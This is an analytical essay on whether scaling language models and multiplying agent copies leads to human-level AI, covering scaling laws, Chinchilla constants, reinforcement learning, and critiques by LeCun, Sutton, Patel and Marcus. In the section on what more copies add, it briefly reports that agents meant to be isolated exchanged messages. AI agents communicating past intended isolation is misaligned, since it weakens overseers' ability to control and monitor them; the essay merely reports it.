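By this measure Google already has the population that Amodei describes, but much of its output is summaries of search results rather than work at the level of a Nobel laureate. Token totals mainly measure computing effort and are a poor guide to practical value, as The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argued about an earlier figure. Totals for direct use by developers, which leave out search, are smaller. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gave 7 billion tokens a minute for Google's own models, and OpenAI (2025) gave 6 billion for its service. Each is roughly 100 million a second or more, again probably including text that the models read.

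Far fewer agents do research inside AI companies. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's monitoring software analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all those decisions came from this platform, each agent made one about every 80 seconds on average.

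OpenAI reports hours of work instead of a headcount. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Thirty thousand agents is a very large research staff, but it is 3% of a million, and human researchers still have to direct and correct much of the work.

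### What more copies add

Extra copies help most when the work can be split into separate jobs, such as checking a million contracts. Research is harder to split, and adding researchers probably brings diminishing returns.

Agents can communicate in large numbers. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages. It is harder to tell whether a team gets more done than a single agent with the same resources.

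*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 that divided research questions among helpers running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent on the company's internal test. But such teams used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate test of finding information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from more computation, and a country organised in such teams would have fewer members for a given number of chips.

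*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same tools and token budgets, across 180 combinations of models, team structures and tasks. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Mistakes also spread much further when agents worked side by side without a coordinator to check them. Better models may waste less effort on coordination than these 2025 models did, but they would still have to do dependent steps in order.

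Many copies can also attempt the same problem. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues let an open model try to fix real software bugs up to 250 times each. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The extra attempts made a weak model better than the best single-attempt system of the time.

It is also much less than independent attempts would achieve. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of fixing any given fault, 20 attempts would have fixed about 97% of them. Instead, the copies kept failing on the same faults. The method also needs a way to recognise a correct answer, and here automatic tests provided it. When the researchers chose among answers by majority vote or with a scoring model, the results stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

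Statistics gives a simple limit on how much copies with shared errors can add by voting or averaging. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the average of n copies is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent judges, and so are a million. Past a certain point, reducing the correlation helps far more than adding copies.

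A company could try to reduce shared errors by mixing models from different developers. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from another developer is still a better check than a second copy of the same model, but its errors are less independent than one might expect.

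## The case that scaling is enough

Millions of copies matter only if a developer can build a system worth copying. Amodei and others expect such a system soon, because for years models have improved by amounts that researchers could predict from the resources they put in.

### The scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, its data or its compute. Researchers find one by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published the formulas that made the idea famous. Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of the ten authors. They trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured the loss on text they had held back. When only one resource limited a model, its loss followed a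 power law:

- for the number of parameters N, L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- for the number of training tokens D, L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- for compute C, in petaflop-days and spent in the best way, L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95, and ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^−0.050, or 0.89. The compute trend held across a 100-million-fold range. The network's shape mattered much less than its size. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the loss.

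These formulas can't hold indefinitely, because they would take the loss to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend would have to flatten eventually. They also recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data, but this advice turned out to be wrong.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They argued that part of the difference from the earlier team's result came from that team's use of one learning-rate schedule (the plan for shrinking the weight adjustments during training) for every run, which made short runs look worse than they were. To test their conclusion, they built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters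 and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It used about as much compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

They also fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, no reader can be sure what a novelist will name the next character. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text.

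The constants in the original paper were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the data points by reading positions and colours off a published graph, then refitted the formula. The original software had stopped before reaching the best fit because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. One of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed this.

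| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original constants imply a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the advice to use about 20. Researchers have therefore corrected both the recipe and the constants since 2020, but neither correction changed the finding that loss falls smoothly with scale.

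### What ten times more compute does to the loss

With the corrected constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is

1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2,085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739

Training compute is about 6ND, so ten times the compute pays for about √10, or 3.16, times as many parameters and 3.16 times as many tokens. The loss becomes

1.8172 + 0.0546 + 0.0493 = 1.9211

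Ten times the compute has lowered the loss by 0.053, or 2.7%. It has removed a third of the part above the floor, which is the only part that training can remove. Each further factor of ten removes another third of what is left:

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
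| 100 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.863 | 0.046 |

Halving the gap takes about 50 times the compute. Small models gain much more in absolute terms. By the same formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 16% for a model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens. This helps explain why Kaplan and colleagues saw such steep improvement in the range they studied. With the original, mistaken constants, the first step from Chinchilla would lower the loss by 3.5% instead of 2.7%.

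These numbers describe one family of models trained on one collection of text, and the largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. The constants would be different for today's sparse models. The estimate of the floor, E, has a standard error of 0.03, which is about a fifth of the distance between Chinchilla's loss and the floor. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that researchers still have no settled explanation of why the loss follows a power law, so people who extrapolate the curve are relying on how well it has held so far.

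### Why better prediction might bring new abilities

Spending ten times as much money brings a 2.7% improvement, which is small per token but compounds over a text. The typical probability that the model gives to the right next token (the geometric mean) rises from 13.9% to 14.6%. Over 1,000 tokens, the larger model gives a human-written passage a probability about 10^23 times as high as the smaller model does.

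The usual argument for expecting new abilities is that the easy gains come first. A model soon learns common words and grammar, which help with nearly every sentence. Predicting the next line of a proof or the result of a lab report is easier if the model can follow the mathematics or chemistry. As the loss falls, more of the remaining improvement should come from skills like these, so a small drop late in training might reflect a bigger gain in understanding than a large drop early on.

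Comparing Chinchilla with Gopher gives a rough idea of how differences in loss relate to differences in skill. On the corrected formula, Gopher's loss is 2.000, only 0.026 above Chinchilla's. That gap is half the reduction expected from ten times the compute. Chinchilla still averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, over seven points better than Gopher. This is only one pair of models, but it shows that a small difference in loss can accompany a noticeable difference in skill.

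OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made this argument in November 2026 using the company's own figures. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he says that a model's abilities come from pretraining and that later training brings them out. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which OpenAI measures on text that its models have not trained on. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of written-out reasoning. Below 0.8, Pachocki reports "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics. These figures come from OpenAI's internal code, so they aren't comparable with the losses in the table above.

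The formula predicts an average over all tokens, with no separate term for chemistry or planning, so it can't show which abilities will appear. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would arrive at these levels. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. This makes it hard to infer from the curve that a particular ability, such as making an original scientific discovery, must be coming.

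Abilities can also improve while the loss hardly changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 is barely better than GPT-4 on OpenAI's graph, although GPT-5.2 is almost three years newer and could do far more. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models. Pachocki could reply that the later training drew out latent abilities that GPT-4 already had. That seems hard to test, because a latent ability that no method has yet brought out looks the same as a missing one.

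In Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, Pachocki admits that OpenAI does not know the floor for its data, and says he expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. He may be right, but then a flattening curve would not count against his view, and loss alone could not settle whether scaling was still working near the floor either.

### The Big Blob of Compute and the Bitter Lesson

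Amodei's version of the view is broader than a formula for text. He told Patel that he had set it out in 2017 in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", when researchers were also scaling up RL on games such as Go and Dota. According to the hypothesis, clever new techniques matter very little, and progress depends on only a few things. As he recalled them, there were seven:

1. how much raw compute the developer has
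2. the quantity of data
3. the quality of the data, and how broad a range it covers
4. how long training lasts
5. an objective function (the score that training tries to improve) that can "scale to the moon"
6. normalisation, and
7. conditioning, which, like normalisation, helps to keep the calculation numerically stable as the network grows.

Predicting the next token is one training objective that scales, and reaching a goal, as in reinforcement learning (RL), is another. Amodei says the goal can be objective, as in mathematics, or more subjective, as with human ratings. He told Patel that he had seen very little since 2017 that did not fit this view.

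The hypothesis is less simple than its name suggests, because it depends heavily on the breadth of the data and the choice of objective. Someone could accept all of it and still doubt that any company can find a way to score novels or scientific judgement that keeps working at enormous scale. Amodei's remaining doubt is about tasks like these.

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of AI. Rich Sutton, a computer scientist best known for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that in the long run, general methods that use more computation have outperformed methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject. In 1997, a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical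 methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision researchers gave up hand-designed edges and shapes. Each time, building in knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers enjoy building in their knowledge and kept doing it.

This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI needs a hand-built module for common sense or grammar, but it is weaker evidence that one particular method will reach human-level AI. Chess search kept improving with faster computers, but it produced a program that could only play chess. In speech recognition, deep learning later overtook the statistical methods that had won the first contest. Both times, more computation helped once someone had found a method that could use it, so the Bitter Lesson could hold even if another method overtakes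 language models. Sutton himself wants systems "that can discover like we can" and now criticizes language models.

### Whether reinforcement learning scales in the same way

The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, but much of the recent improvement has come from RL. When Patel said that there was no publicly known scaling law for RL, Amodei answered that "it's actually just the same". He said that other companies had published results in which each tenfold increase in training time added about the same number of points to a model's score on mathematics contests, and that Anthropic saw this too, on a wide variety of tasks.

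The contest results are public, but contest problems have short, checkable answers and are among the most favourable cases for RL. The wider range of tasks matters more, and Amodei gave no figures for it, so outsiders have only his word, though he is better placed than most to know.

Amodei bases his argument that RL will produce general ability on an analogy with the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, OpenAI's first two GPT models. As he remembers it, GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction, and getting better at predicting it did not help much with other kinds of text. GPT-2 trained on a broad set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalise. Amodei recalls giving the model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, although it had never seen that exact task. He thinks RL is going through the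 same change. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are now adding many other tasks. On this view, the aim is to train the model on a wide enough range of tasks that it can also handle ones it wasn't trained on.

Published evidence supports the pretraining half of the analogy. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on web text and tested them on other kinds of writing, including books and Wikipedia. The loss on these other texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, but it fell in step with the loss on web text as the models improved. For RL, Amodei says that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from tasks that can be checked to tasks that can't.

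In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that skill spreads so easily from one task to another. If it did, he argues, AI companies would not need to pay for so much specialised material. He describes job listings for people to convert old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to write template market research. He thinks each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times in training, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. RL also needs a model that already has some chance of success, since otherwise there are no good attempts to reinforce.

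Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. Amodei calls the difference a genuine puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's own learning, because a model starts with random weights while a human brain starts with evolved structure. He also says that a trained model learns quickly from material in its context window.

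Developers would spend heavily on specialised tasks whether they were after breadth, as Amodei says, or needed separate data for each skill, as Patel says, so the spending doesn't show which of them is right. A better test would be to leave a whole family of tasks, such as tax planning, out of training and see whether the model gets better at it as the number of unrelated RL tasks grows. Amodei's analogy implies that it would, but if Patel is right, most of the improvement should come only once tax planning itself is in the training data.

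### The argument as a set of premises

Aschenbrenner made an influential earlier version of the whole argument in *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms were adding another half, so "effective compute" was growing about tenfold a year. He added gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools. He compared the four years of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student, and expected another jump of that size by 2027. Amodei also compares models to levels of schooling, saying they have advanced from high school to doctoral and professional work. The comparison is loose, because a model can pass doctoral exams and still fail at things a new office worker learns in a week.

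In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gives a compressed version of his own argument. With the assumption about inputs made explicit, it has four premises:

1. AI systems have improved smoothly and predictably with scale for about a decade.
2. The improvement extends to nearly every cognitive skill that anyone can measure.
3. Compute, data and training tasks will keep growing for some years.
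4. AI now speeds up its own development.

He concludes that if the trend continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years, though he grants that its continuation "is not certain". The fourth premise shortens the predicted timeline, but the forecast doesn't depend on it. Without that premise, the argument would still support something like his 90% probability within ten years, though his "decent chance" within one or two would be harder to support.

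People who think scaling has begun to give poor returns dispute the smooth trend. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the scaling laws predict "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities" as computing power increases. The published formulas predict only a loss, which falls more and more slowly as compute is added. If compute grows fivefold a year, the corrected Chinchilla formula implies that the loss above the floor shrinks by about a quarter each year. Showing that abilities grow exponentially requires measuring them separately, and the result depends on the measure used.

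Disputes about test scores concern the second premise. Amodei limits his claim to skills "we are able to measure", which are mostly short tasks with clear answers. If high scores come from practice on similar problems, the trend might be weaker evidence of general intelligence than he thinks. Other critics say that scaling helps but doesn't produce particular abilities, above all learning on the job. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage fits their view, because that skill was measurable and had not improved with the rest.

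The expectation that inputs will keep growing can be challenged on physical and economic grounds. The world's AI computing capacity grew about a thousandfold, or roughly fivefold a year, between the beginning of 2022 and spring 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026). Part of this growth came from reserves that the industry can use only once. Factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mainly for video games, and vast amounts of text were already in digital form.

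GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published by the AI publication Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI explains that OpenAI did not have enough chips. A model a hundred times larger every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he considers unrealistic. One every three years would require about fivefold annual growth, which might be feasible. Models can probably keep growing for a while, but not at the pace of the early GPT models. OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply again in 2026, according to Free Press Journal.

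OpenAI attributes that fall, its fastest recent progress, mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation. This qualifies Amodei's claim that AI is speeding up its own development. OpenAI's Pachocki agrees with Amodei about the direction, and thinks that AI-driven research could bring "an avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Critics of Amodei's claim argue that research is limited by the supply of chips and the time experiments take, and that extra AI researchers would not remove those limits.

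Someone can accept all four premises and still object that language models are the wrong kind of system. The argument also assumes that a system improving in this way will eventually reach human level, which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that the field will not get to human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". He expects the missing ability to come from a world model that language models don't learn. A similar doubt applies to whole jobs, since a model could do well on every separate task and still lack what Patel's video editors learn over months. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told an interviewer that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025, and that AI has now returned to an age of research, "just with big computers".

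## The case that language models are the wrong kind of system

LeCun has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with James Manyika of Google, he says that this first requires a few conceptual breakthroughs and that scaling up the present approach will not be enough. He argues that text contains too little information about the world, that errors build up as a model writes, and that language models cannot plan because they do not predict the consequences of actions. After leaving Meta in November 2025, he founded AMI Labs to build an alternative. The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*, so he too has a financial interest in whether scaling language models is enough.

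### How much a child sees

LeCun argues that nobody will reach human-level AI by training on text alone, because a young child takes in more data through vision than a large language model gets from text. A clip of him making this argument circulated in November 2026, and Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) gives his arithmetic. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, almost all the public text on the internet. At three bytes a token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and the optic nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through vision alone.

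LeCun's estimates have changed a good deal. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an earlier interview, he put the optic nerve at 20 megabytes a second and the model's training text at 20 terabytes, so the child had seen about fifty times as much data as the model had read. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes an estimate of one megabyte a second, which gives the child about 58 terabytes, compared with about 100 terabytes of text. Training sets have grown, but most of the change comes from his lower estimate for the optic nerve.

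A more basic objection is that bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Visual data is highly redundant, because neighbouring points and successive moments look nearly the same. An hour of looking at a blank wall would add 7.2 gigabytes to the child's total, while a few kilobytes of a textbook can hold what took chemists decades to find out. LeCun replies that redundancy makes learning possible, according to TeamDay's summary in *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough*. He is right that a learner can find patterns only where one part of the data helps to predict another, and could learn nothing from pure noise. But if so, the number of bytes is weak evidence of which source offers more to learn. People blind from birth also develop normal intelligence without any of these 115 terabytes, although they have hearing, touch and the ability to act.

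The comparison does suggest an answer to Patel's puzzle about why models need so much more text than people do. By the time children learn to talk, they already know a lot about objects and space. LeCun gives the example of babies of about eight months, who throw toy after toy from a high chair and watch them fall. By ten months they expect things to fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them.

This is a reasonable objection to training on text alone, but leading models now also train on images, and some on sound and video. Video is also plentiful. According to TeamDay's summary, 10^14 bytes is about 15,000 hours of video, or what people upload to YouTube in half an hour. The argument applies to these newer models only if LeCun is also right that predicting tokens is a bad way to learn from video.

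### Whether errors build up

Suppose that every token a language model writes has the same chance e of being a mistake, whatever came before it. The chance that an answer of n tokens contains no mistakes is then

(1 − e)^n

| Chance of a mistake per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
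| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun infers that long answers are bound to go wrong. His arithmetic is correct, but an answer can be good without being flawless. In a blog post, the supply-chain software company Lokad objects that the argument would work only if there were a single correct answer. Most questions have many, and a clumsy word in a proof does not make it invalid.

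The formula also treats mistakes as independent. In practice, the risk is concentrated at a few difficult choices, such as which method to try, and there is almost none in finishing a long word. One mistake can also make later ones more likely. For example, the model that immediately answered "sugar cube" to the riddle in the safety report went on to argue for that answer.

The most important omission is that models can correct themselves. Patel describes watching a model start on a mathematics problem, notice that its approach was wrong and begin again with another. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability r. In a long answer, the chance that it is on the right track at any given point settles at

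r / (e + r)

If e is 1 in 1,000 and r is 1 in 100, this is 91%, however long the answer is. If the model never notices some of its mistakes, the chance does fall as the answer gets longer, but much more slowly. If the model fails to correct one mistake in a hundred, its chance of finishing 10,000 tokens without an uncorrected mistake is about 90%, compared with 0.005% if it corrected none.

Correcting mistakes seems to matter a great deal in practice. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 typically needed up to a million tokens for an hour's worth of human work. A model that could not recover from any mistake would need an error rate below 1 in 1.4 million tokens to finish a task of that length half the time. It seems much more likely that GPT-5 made many mistakes and fixed the ones that mattered, often because a program failed to run and the failure helped it locate the problem.

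LeCun's argument therefore fails in its simple form against reasoning models and agents. It still applies to long projects whose mistakes show up only much later, such as a business plan based on a false assumption. His own approach has the same difficulty. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, explains that errors also compound when a world model predicts far ahead in many small steps.

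### Planning and the trouble with video

LeCun argues that a system with a world model can plan by choosing a goal and searching for actions that the world model predicts will achieve it. People can do this in situations they have never met. LeCun says that a "pure" language model goes straight from question to answer without searching, so its developers have to train it for every kind of situation. No amount of training will cover every unusual question, and a language model that seemed brilliant can look stupid on the ones left out.

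He grants Manyika that some systems do search, by generating many candidate answers and using a second network to pick the best. He also grants that a system can check its own programs and proofs and learn from the results. But he calls the search "very primitive" and thinks it should take place among abstract representations of the world instead of words. Applied to the language models of late 2026, his objection is mainly about efficiency, because a reasoning model that tries an approach, abandons it and tries another is already searching in text. Searching in text works well for algebra but seems poorly suited to working out how to get a sofa through a doorway.

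LeCun's main evidence is what machines still cannot do in the physical world. In Paris in July 2026, he said there are no domestic robots, no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, and no machines that can do what a house cat does, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. Columbia Engineering reports that he also compared machines with a 17-year-old, who can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice.

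This evidence would do little to weaken Amodei's claim, because his definition does not require a body. LeCun agrees that language models are getting really good at writing code, but he told Wired that this will not lead to human-level intelligence "at all", according to The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. They could both be right about software. They disagree more directly about experimental science. Amodei expects his geniuses to direct laboratory work, and a scientist who cannot predict what an intervention will do to cells or materials has to run far more experiments.

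LeCun says that researchers have tried training models to predict the next frame of a video as language models predict the next word, by cutting frames into squares and treating them as tokens, and that it "doesn't work that well". A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but no one can write down a probability for every possible picture. When a camera pans across a room, the model cannot predict exactly what will come into view, and if it must make a single prediction, it produces a blurry average of the possibilities.

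Modern video generators avoid much of the blur because they learn to produce one plausible outcome at a time instead of an average. Their bigger problem is speed. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, reports that a system that generates pixels needed about four minutes to plan each robot action, compared with about 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, which uses the architecture LeCun favours.

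### LeCun's alternative

That architecture is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder, E, turns an observation o, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers. A predictor, F, takes this list and an action a, and predicts the list for the next observation. In its simplest form, training reduces the error

‖F(E(o_now), a) − E(o_next)‖²

The model never has to reproduce the image. Since the encoder and the predictor learn together, the encoder can leave out whatever the predictor cannot predict, such as where each droplet will land when a bottle breaks. The encoder could also reduce the error to zero without learning anything useful, by giving every image the same list. Zhang and colleagues prevent this with a penalty that forces the lists to spread out. To plan, software encodes a picture of the goal and adjusts the proposed actions until the predicted result is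 as close as possible to the encoded goal.

H-JEPA stacks several of these models. In the experiments, each level predicted twice as far ahead per step as the one below and gave it intermediate goals. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, using three levels raised the success rate from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation needed for planning. The higher levels showed the kind of abstraction LeCun had hoped for, since they retained the robot's location but lost the positions of its legs, which change too quickly to predict far ahead.

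It did not appear everywhere, though. On tasks such as handling objects, the higher levels threw away little detail, because the fast and slow parts of the data changed at more similar speeds. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, a third level made the system worse, probably because the recordings were too short to train it properly. A fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%. The experiments were run in simulation with a fixed camera, apart from a test on recordings of real robots, in which no robot carried out the plans.

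Planning this way also requires a lot of search. According to *WARP-JEPA* (2026), a follow-up, H-JEPA starts with 25 to 800 action sequences at each level and adjusts them up to 90 times, then carries out ten steps and plans again. WARP-JEPA uses a network to propose several plans at once instead of making these adjustments, then picks the best plan. LeCun calls this method primitive when language models use it, but WARP-JEPA applies it to abstract representations, as he recommends.

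Other results support his central claim that predicting abstractions is better than predicting raw detail. In *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that prediction in an abstract space worked better when observations were unpredictable and planning was hard. According to French Tech Journal's *V-JEPA 2.1*, a small model called LeWorldModel registered impossible events, such as an object teleporting, as surprising. But models built on pretrained encoders still did better in complex three-dimensional scenes.

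*RoboJEPA* (2026) reports a scaling law for robot world models: their predictions improve at a predictable rate with more parameters and more demonstrations, and planning improves along with prediction. The largest predictor had 8 billion parameters, and the result had not yet been independently replicated by mid-October, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). If it holds up, LeCun's approach will depend on scale too, and the dispute will be about which kind of model to scale.

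None of this shows that JEPA leads to human-level AI. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints by researchers close to LeCun found current models to be brittle. The forecaster FutureSearch notes that a recent AMI result with a robot arm used a laboratory's own test and did not compare the system with the best language models. JEPA models have so far competed mainly at control and perception, not at law, programming or mathematics. They are therefore a promising route to skills that language models lack, but no one has yet shown that they can replace language models.

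### Imitation without goals

Many people cite Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* in support of scaling language models, but Sutton thinks the models may turn out to be another example of what he warned against. He explained why to Patel in *Richard Sutton* (September 2025). In his view, a model trained on text learns to copy what people did or said in a situation. It can predict what a person would say, but not what will happen. When it talks to a user, it has no way to tell whether its reply was right, because imitation provides no goal that would make one reply better than another.

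Patel suggested that predicting the next token was a goal. Sutton answered that a real goal involves changing the world, and a model does not influence the text it predicts. His distinction between words and events is less clear-cut than it sounds, because training text includes laboratory reports, court judgments and the output of programs. A model that predicts these well has had to learn something about how outcomes depend on what came before. But it learns this second-hand and cannot test it by trying something.

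Sutton prefers an agent that learns continually from a stream of sensations, actions and rewards. One part predicts the consequences of actions, and another predicts how well things will turn out, which lets the agent learn long before the final result. Taking an opponent's piece in chess raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise immediately reinforces the move. He thinks the same mechanism could guide someone building a company who will not be paid for ten years.

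Patel objected that RL already gives language models goals, and that a model trained with it had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that such a model has the goal of finding a proof. But he said that mathematics is mostly computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by seeing what happens.

Developers have since moved some way towards what Sutton wants by training models in practice environments, like those of K2-Horizon, where actions have consequences. The objection that language models have no goals therefore applies to pretraining but not to the leading systems of late 2026. Sutton could still say that these environments are small and artificial, and that learning stops when the developer releases the model. A surprise can change what a released model writes next, but it does not change the weights. His objection about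 learning after release is as strong as before, and it leads to the wider argument about continual learning.

Sutton and Patel also disagreed about whether imitation is a good place to start. Patel thinks it is, because it gives RL some successes to reinforce. He gave the example of Arctic hunters, who have to copy their elders because they could never work out for themselves every step of catching a seal and preparing the meat safely. Sutton called imitation a small addition to the trial-and-error learning that people share with squirrels. He conceded that researchers could in principle start from human knowledge, but said that in practice they get attached to it and their systems do worse than ones that learn from experience. For example, AlphaZero, which learned Go without human games, was better than AlphaGo, which had used them.

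Go is an unusually favourable example for Sutton because a computer can play millions of games overnight and always determine who won. A system that learned chemistry from nothing would have to wait for real reactions or rely on simulations built from what people already knew. That is a strong practical reason to begin with text. Sutton may well be right that something else will eventually overtake language models, but we can't infer from the history he relies on how far they will get first.

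### Abstraction and symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are unreliable at abstraction. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) he described a small network that learned to copy binary numbers from examples that were all even, and so ended in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it copied the other digits but still put 0 at the end. A person would have seen that the rule was to repeat the input. Marcus concluded that intelligent systems need explicit symbols, such as the x in an equation, and rules that apply to anything x stands for. He also wants them to keep an explicit model of the situation that they can update. As examples of systems without one, he cites chatbots that can recite the rules of chess but still make illegal moves.

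Today's models can easily copy an unfamiliar string of digits, so the original example no longer distinguishes networks from people. The wider complaint about reliability is harder to dismiss, and it is one reason researchers test abstraction with unfamiliar puzzles, such as those in François Chollet's ARC-AGI.

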